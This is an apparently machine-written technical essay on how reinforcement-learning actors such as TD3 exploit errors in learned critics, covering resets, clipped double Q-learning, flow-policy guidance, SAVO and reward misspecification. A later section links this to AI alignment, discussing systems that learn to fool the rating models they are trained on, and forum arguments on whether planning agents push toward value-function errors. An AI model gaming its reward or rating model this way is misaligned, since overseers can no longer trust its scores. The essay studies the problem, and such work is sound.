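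The success of resets supports the same conclusion. Resetting the weights to random values doesn't limit what the critic can output afterwards, but it lowered overestimation more than clipped double Q-learning did. Resets may work by erasing errors that the critic learned from its scarce early data. If so, some of what actors exploit is old mistakes that the network has trouble unlearning, rather than extrapolation errors.

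The average may also do better because the agent explores more. Taking the minimum can steer the agent away from states where its critics disagree, so it may miss rewards there. Dropping the minimum would then help even if layer normalization had no effect on critic errors. Results on Hopper Hop support this explanation, because CDQ lowered scores on that task with and without layer normalization.

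The Gym version of Hopper also has a one-legged robot, but the episode ends when the robot falls, and TD3 lost 44% of its score there without CDQ. In Hopper Hop, a fall does not end the episode, and the robot earns nothing unless it moves forward while upright. The caution that comes from taking the minimum of the two critics protects the reward in Gym's Hopper but can keep the robot from finding any in Hopper Hop, so how useful the minimum is depends on the task as well as on the critic's network.

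## Which actions the actor finds, and what that says about its goals

Scores can show that an actor did worse without one of TD3's fixes, but not why. To find out whether the actor exploited critic errors, researchers have to compare the critic's value estimates for its actions with the returns those actions produce, and measure how far the actions lie from the critic's training data. Few studies do this, and the clearest one concerns a different kind of policy from TD3's.

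### High scores and poor results

A flow policy builds each action in steps. It starts from random noise, and a network moves that noise a little at a time until it resembles an action from a dataset of recorded behaviour. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy purely by imitation. They trained a critic separately on the same dataset and used it only while the simulated robot was acting. At each step, they added the critic's slope $g$ to the network's movement $v$:

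$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\left(v(s,a_t,t) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, g\right).$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), $\delta$ is the step size, and $1/\beta$ sets how strongly the critic influences the action.

The outcome depends on where the method measures the slope. The simplest choice is the unfinished action $a_t$, but the critic was trained only on finished actions, so it has to extrapolate there. Zhou and colleagues' method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), instead estimates the finished action with one long step, $a_t + (1-t)\,v$, and measures the slope at that estimate. For comparison, they drew several finished actions from the imitation policy and kept the one with the highest critic score, which is known as best-of-N sampling.

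Across 20 simulated manipulation tasks, steering by the critic's slope at the unfinished action gave higher critic scores than any other method, including best-of-N sampling, but it performed poorly. Its actions were also the farthest from the best-of-N actions and from anything in the dataset. Among the other methods, higher critic scores went roughly with better performance. Steering by the slope at the unfinished action therefore almost certainly found actions that the critic overrates.

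Some of the poor performance may also come from measuring the critic's slope at the unfinished action, where it can point the wrong way. In a one-dimensional example, steering by this slope ended at a wrong action even though the critic was exactly right. But this kind of misdirection should lower the critic's score for the final action, and on the 20 tasks the score rose. In a separate test on five goal-reaching environments, steering this way beat QGF on the easiest environment and lost to it on the harder ones.

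The critic in the main experiments took the lower of two networks' estimates, but this did not prevent exploitation of its errors. Its training targets used only actions from the dataset, so there was no feedback loop between actor and critic. A search can therefore find overrated actions even in a critic that never learns from that search. TD3 does have this feedback loop, which makes the problem worse by carrying inflated values back to earlier states.

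Choosing the best of 16 samples worked better than choosing the best of 4, so searching harder was not harmful in itself. In most environments, a stronger weight on the critic also helped QGF until the weight was large enough to push the actions away from the data. Sampling from the imitation policy keeps the candidates close to recorded actions, where the critic is more reliable.

### How much a small critic error can change a policy

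Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove a lemma about how critic errors become policy errors. It concerns policies that start from a pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and raise the probability of actions with high scores:

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s).$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the critic's scores matter. Suppose the learned critic is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for any action. The lemma compares the policy it produces, $\pi_{\tilde Q}$, with the policy that the true values would produce:

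$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_Q \,\|\, \pi_{\tilde Q}) \le 2\beta\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi_Q, \pi_{\tilde Q}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2\beta\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

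The proof needs only two steps:

1. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ changes the factor $e^{\beta Q}$ for each action by a factor of at most $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$ in either direction.
2. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and the sum that rescales them also changes by a factor of at most $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$.

The probability of any action therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$, and both bounds follow from this.

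Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under the pretrained policy, but the critic rates one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. With these same errors, the new policy picks the overrated action 55% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time when $\beta = 10$. When $\beta = 100$, the odds are about 485 million to 1 in its favor.

The change in the odds between two actions can grow exponentially with $\beta\varepsilon$, but the change in the policy as a whole, measured by total variation, cannot exceed 1. The lemma's bound on total variation does grow exponentially, and it gives no information once $\beta\varepsilon$ is above about 0.55, where the bound passes 1. The exact worst case under the lemma's assumptions is $\tanh(\beta\varepsilon/2)$, which grows steadily at first and then levels off. For $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ it is 0.46, while the bound is 3.2.

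A large change in the policy can also do little harm. In the example, the two actions are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by preferring one of them. If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the action with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent loses at most 0.2 in a single decision, although losing that much at every step adds up to 20 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The greater danger is that $\varepsilon$ is large, because it must bound the error for every action, including those far from the data.

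The lemma does not apply directly to TD3, whose actor outputs a single action and has no pretrained policy. The closest comparison is the limit of very large $\beta$, where the reweighted policy always takes the critic's highest-scored action and both bounds become useless. TD3's actor follows the critic's gradient only to nearby maxima, so it is less exposed to distant errors than that policy is. But it lacks the protection that a pretrained policy gives. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ makes an overrated action a million times less likely than a good one, the critic must score the overrated action about $13.8/\beta$ higher before the two become equally likely. TD3's actor can move toward an overrated action if the critic's score simply increases in that direction.

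Dong and colleagues saw the kind of collapse they warn about when they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can. Two versions of an earlier method with a fixed $\beta$ fell from more than 80% success to nearly zero, while their training loss grew beyond $10^{20}$. Limiting gradient size did not prevent this. Their new method, which adjusts how far the policy may move from the pretrained one, stayed stable. Across 50 other tasks, it succeeded 68% of the time when learning from fixed data, versus 46% for the strongest alternative. The collapse fits the lemma, but a loss that large could also come from the numerical procedure that trains the policy.

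### Are exploited actions adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A common way to make one is to follow the network's gradient with respect to its input, which is also how TD3's actor improves its actions. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *SPAR* that following a critic's gradient can degenerate into "generating adversarial examples for the critic". This is an interpretation from their review of earlier work, where they cite a previous paper for it, and their experiments do not test it directly.

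The comparison with adversarial examples fits best when the critic learns from fixed data. An attacker usually works on a network that has stopped learning, and an actor that trains on a fixed dataset is in a similar position because no new experience corrects the critic. In TD3's usual setting, the agent tries the actions its actor proposes and stores the resulting low rewards in the replay buffer. The critic then trains on the inputs that exposed its errors, which is closer to the standard defence against adversarial examples than to the attack.

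Zhao and colleagues measured how far following the critic's gradient takes actions from the recorded data. Their method keeps a policy trained by imitation and learns a correction to its actions. One version trains the correction by following the critic's gradient. The other samples several corrections, gives more weight to those with higher scores, and trains towards the weighted mixture, without using the gradient. On a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, the gradient version reached a distance of 6.32 from the nearest recorded actions and the sampling version 0.98, on a scale where 1 marks roughly the edge of the data.

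Actions far from the data did not always fail. At the middle setting for the critic's influence, the slope-following version scored 74.1 on the pen task and the sampling version 76.2, a small gap for three runs each. On a large maze, they scored 21.6 and 71.0, respectively. Actions outside the data can be good, bad or harmless, so distance alone does not show that the actor is exploiting critic errors. The result from Zhou and colleagues is stronger evidence because it combines distance with unusually high critic scores and poor performance.

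A different experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on TD3. It trains the actor to maximize the average score of several critics minus a penalty for their disagreement. The critics learn only from recorded actions and then stay frozen, so the penalty mainly affects which actions the actor chooses and has little effect on what the critics learn. Without it, the score on the pen task fell from 76.2 to 39.2, and on a Hopper dataset from 101.9 to 55.2. A penalty four times as large did slightly worse than the best setting on both. Pessimism can therefore protect an actor directly, while TD3 uses it only in the critics' targets and trains the actor to maximize one critic's unmodified score. The comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues learn from fixed data and also use the penalized score to decide whether to apply a correction when the robot acts.

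### Actors that stop too early

An actor can also choose poor actions because it gets stuck at a local maximum of the critic's score. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) plots the critic's score against the action in individual states and shows TD3 actors stuck at low local maxima, although the same critic scores other actions much higher. The paper studies tasks in which this is likely. In its restricted versions of Hopper and other simulated robots, only actions inside certain regions have any effect, so ineffective actions separate the good ones. In a recommendation task, 10,000 items are scattered through a continuous space, and neighbouring items can have very different values.

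Their remedy, Successive Actors for Value Optimization (SAVO), adds more actors to TD3:

1. The first actor climbs the critic as usual and proposes an action $a_0$.
2. The algorithm builds a second score, $\max\{Q(s,a),\, Q(s,a_0)\}$, which raises every lower score to the level of the first proposal. If $a_0$ scores 5, every peak below 5 disappears into a flat plain.
3. A second actor climbs this modified score, and further actors repeat the process with all earlier proposals.
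4. The agent takes the proposal to which the critic gives the highest score.

The modified score has no gradient where it is flat, so each actor follows the gradient uphill on a neural network trained to approximate that score. The network is smoother than the score and usually still slopes towards the remaining peaks.

SAVO did better than TD3 across seven difficult tasks with 10 runs each. In one comparison, the return rose from 1,108 to 2,927 and then 3,517 as Jain and colleagues added actors, while the time to choose an action about doubled. They also trained an agent with three actors until it performed nearly optimally, then removed two of them. Performance fell sharply with the same critic because the remaining actor could not find the good actions by itself, even though they had high critic values.

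This failure is the opposite of critic exploitation, because a more thorough search of the critic's scores led to higher returns. Both failures come from the actor's local search. In the first section's example, an actor that starts at 0.3 never reaches the false peak near 0.8, and would miss a real peak there for the same reason. A stronger search helps when the critic's highest peaks are real and hurts when they are errors. SAVO's agents acted in the environment throughout training, so the rewards could correct overrated actions, and the critics' targets still used the minimum. The flow policies of Zhou and colleagues searched a critic trained on fixed data, without such corrections.

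Jain and colleagues removed target policy smoothing from SAVO and found that adding it back lowered performance. Smoothing flattens narrow peaks in the critic's value estimates whether they are real or false, and on these tasks many of the real ones are narrow. Resetting the actor and critic weights did not help TD3 on a grid-world task, although resets had helped SAC on other tasks. A reset can erase old errors, but the new actor still has to find good actions by gradient ascent on an equally uneven value function.

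SAVO brought no gain on the standard, unrestricted robots, and the plots for ordinary Hopper showed a path from the actor's region to the best action. Weak search therefore probably does not explain why performance on Hopper dropped so much when Fujimoto and colleagues removed clipped double Q-learning. Critic errors are a better explanation, though no one inspected the actions the actor chose in that experiment.

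### Three meanings of exploitation

When people say that an actor exploits its critic, they may mean any of three things:

1. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates.
2. The actor's weights come to encode the critic's errors.
3. The actor pursues a high critic score as a goal.

The evidence from TD3 supports the claim that training moves the actor toward actions the critic overestimates. The actor's update follows the critic's slope, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind produces overestimation under certain conditions. In their Hopper experiment, the value estimates diverged only when the policy was learning. Scores also drop without clipped double Q-learning, which is consistent with this claim, although several other effects could contribute. This evidence is about how training changes the actor's parameters, and it would apply equally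 to an actor that was a simple table with one action for each state.

Whether the actor encodes the critic's errors depends on what "encodes" means. In a narrow sense, an actor that has climbed the false peak does encode the error, because its weights now make it output 0.79 as a result of the critic being wrong there, and it would keep doing so if someone deleted the critic. A broader claim is that the actor has learned something general about the critic's flaws, which would lead it to exploit them in states that never occurred in training.

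The update gives the actor only limited information about the critic's errors. For each state, the actor receives the critic's slope at one action, which is six numbers for HalfCheetah. At an action of 0.3, the false bump near 0.8 adds about 0.0004 to a slope of −0.6, so an actor that stays there learns almost nothing about the bump. Because one network serves all states, an actor that climbs many similar false peaks might still learn what they have in common. Researchers could test this by planting an error in a critic that depends on a visible feature of the state, training an actor on that critic, and then placing the frozen actor in new states with that feature. TD3's ablations don't include such a test.

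The claim that the actor's goal is a high critic score requires more evidence. The actor would need to estimate that score internally and choose actions because they raise it. TD3's actor calculates an action from the state in one pass without using the critics, so deleting them after training doesn't change its actions. If the flawed critic were replaced with a perfect one, the actor would still choose 0.79 until further training changed its output.

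Some of the other systems in this section do use the critic while acting:

| System | Trains its policy with the critic | Uses the critic while acting |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Yes | No |
| SAVO | Yes | Yes, to choose between proposals |
| QGF | No | Yes, to steer each step |
| SPAR | Yes | Yes, to accept or reject a correction |

Replacing the critic would immediately change what these three systems do, so in that sense they select actions for their scores. But researchers wrote the selection procedure, so it does not show that a network inside the system learned to value high scores. QGF's network, for example, learned only to imitate, yet the complete system can still exploit the critic's errors if it measures the slope in the wrong place.

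The results give no reason to think that TD3's actor has learned its own estimate of value, because gradient steps on an ordinary function from states to actions already explain them. A large network could in principle learn one, though, and the absence of a critic at run time does not rule that out.

### Does a critic teach the actor its flaws?

Similar questions arise in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because many proposals train one model on another's ratings. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the rating model a helper and argues that training tends to exploit it. A system trained to get high ratings can do so by finding inputs that fool the helper, just as it can by doing the task properly. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward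 model and low to medium for imitation, where training only pushes the system to match demonstrations, though it describes these ratings as subjective.

FAR.AI's argument applies even if the trained system has no intention of cheating, because the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent. In TD3, the critic is the helper and the actor's gradient steps are the adversary. FAR.AI also notes that continued corrections to the helper can reduce the problem, but that the main system may find new errors faster than people can correct them. Similarly, TD3's actor can find new critic errors faster than training corrects them, and delayed policy updates slow the actor down.

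Better networks might make fewer errors, but FAR.AI doubts that this will be enough. Its researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of their games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent was trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, which was no longer learning, so the result is stronger evidence about attacks on finished systems than about an actor whose critic keeps learning.

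In a discussion on an alignment forum, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust*, the person who posed the question doubted that the learning system itself would look for such errors, since a system that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe for some other reason. The first commenter to answer said that planning creates pressure towards such errors. In the commenter's example, an agent uses a world model to predict the results of many possible actions and a value network to rate them. The search returns whatever gets the highest rating, so if errors in the value network produce very high ratings, the search will tend to find them.

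A second commenter objected that a capable agent builds plans from approaches that worked before instead of searching through every possible plan. It was also reinforced in training for achieving the task, so it has no particular reason to look for flaws in its own value function. On this view, an agent "could apply" pressure to errors in its value function, but their existence doesn't show that it will.

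The first commenter then argued that training could preserve a habit of trying unusual tricks, even if each critic error is corrected. Suppose the actor finds a critic error about once every 100 steps, and correcting the critic takes about 50 steps. During those 50 steps, training strengthens whatever part of the actor tries unusual tricks. The correction doesn't directly weaken that part, so the habit may survive until the next error. The second commenter replied that training keeps strengthening the parts that do the task properly, so the habit should lose influence relative to them.

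TD3 fits neither account completely. Once its critic has learned that the action 0.79 earns little, the critic's slope there points back towards 0, and the actor's next updates move its action away from 0.79. The correction therefore reaches the actor, but as a change of action in particular states. If the actor had formed a general tendency to exploit the critic, TD3's updates would not specifically target it.

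Some people expect a critic's flaws to carry over to the policy because the critic's gradients contain a lot of information about it, including its errors. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training pushes the policy more strongly towards them, and in a new environment with a bucket of blue paint, a sufficiently flexible policy might paint ordinary diamonds blue. Others argue that a policy learns only from what happened in training. If an agent never reached a situation in which it could make counterfeit money, the high value the critic assigns to counterfeit money never influenced the agent.

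TD3 trains its actor only on states in the replay buffer, so a critic error confined to unvisited states cannot affect the actor through the actor's own gradient. But in each buffer state, the update uses the critic's slope at the action the actor currently proposes, even if the agent has never tried that action there. The critic's extrapolation can therefore pull the actor towards untried actions. Extrapolation errors also reach the actor indirectly, because the critic's targets include estimates for untried actions at the next state.

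The standard TD3 experiments train and test on the same task, so they don't provide evidence about new environments. They show exploitation during training, while the blue paint example concerns how a policy generalizes afterwards. The TD3 actor is also a small network that controls joints and does not do the kind of planning both commenters had in mind, so its lack of an evident goal is little evidence about larger systems that plan.

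### A flawed reward is a separate problem

Even a perfect critic can lead an actor to unwanted behaviour if the reward is wrong. Critic error is the difference between the critic's estimate and the return the policy actually earns, while reward error is the difference between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted. Comparing the critic's estimates with real returns reveals only critic error, because those returns are sums of the same flawed reward.

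Seo and colleagues describe a case in which the reward may have been at fault. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with a reward function that earlier work had tuned for PPO, which learns only from fresh data. PPO produced a natural gait, but FastTD3, with the same reward, produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unsuitable for a real robot. After they strengthened the penalty terms in the reward, FastTD3 learned a smooth gait. PPO learned slowly with the new reward, and its gait was too slow to be useful.

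The gait that designers want may earn a high reward but not the highest. Suppose a natural gait earns 1.00 per step and a gait with jerky arms earns 1.02 because the arms help with balance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their values are 100 and 102. A perfect critic would output these values, so an actor that switches to the jerky gait is correctly maximizing the reward. A penalty of 0.05 per step for jerky movement would lower that gait's value to 97, making the natural gait better. An algorithm that finds small advantages less reliably might settle on the natural gait under both rewards.

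None of TD3's three fixes corrects a reward that favours movements the designers didn't want. The observed reward enters the target unchanged. The minimum and the smoothing noise change only the estimate of later value added to it, and the delay changes when the actor learns. If both critics correctly predict that a jerky gait is worth 102, the minimum has no effect. Smoothing lowers the value of behaviour that depends on very precise actions, so it could happen to discourage some unwanted movements, but it could equally penalize a precise movement that the designers wanted.

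Seo and colleagues hypothesize that a mismatch between reward and algorithm caused the abrupt movements. Critic error could also have caused them if FastTD3's critics overrated them, and stronger penalties could have hidden that problem by lowering the movements' scores. Comparing the two gaits under the original reward would help separate these explanations. If the jerky gait's actual return was at least as high as the natural one's, the reward failed to express what the designers wanted. If its return was lower but the critics scored it higher, the actor had exploited critic error.
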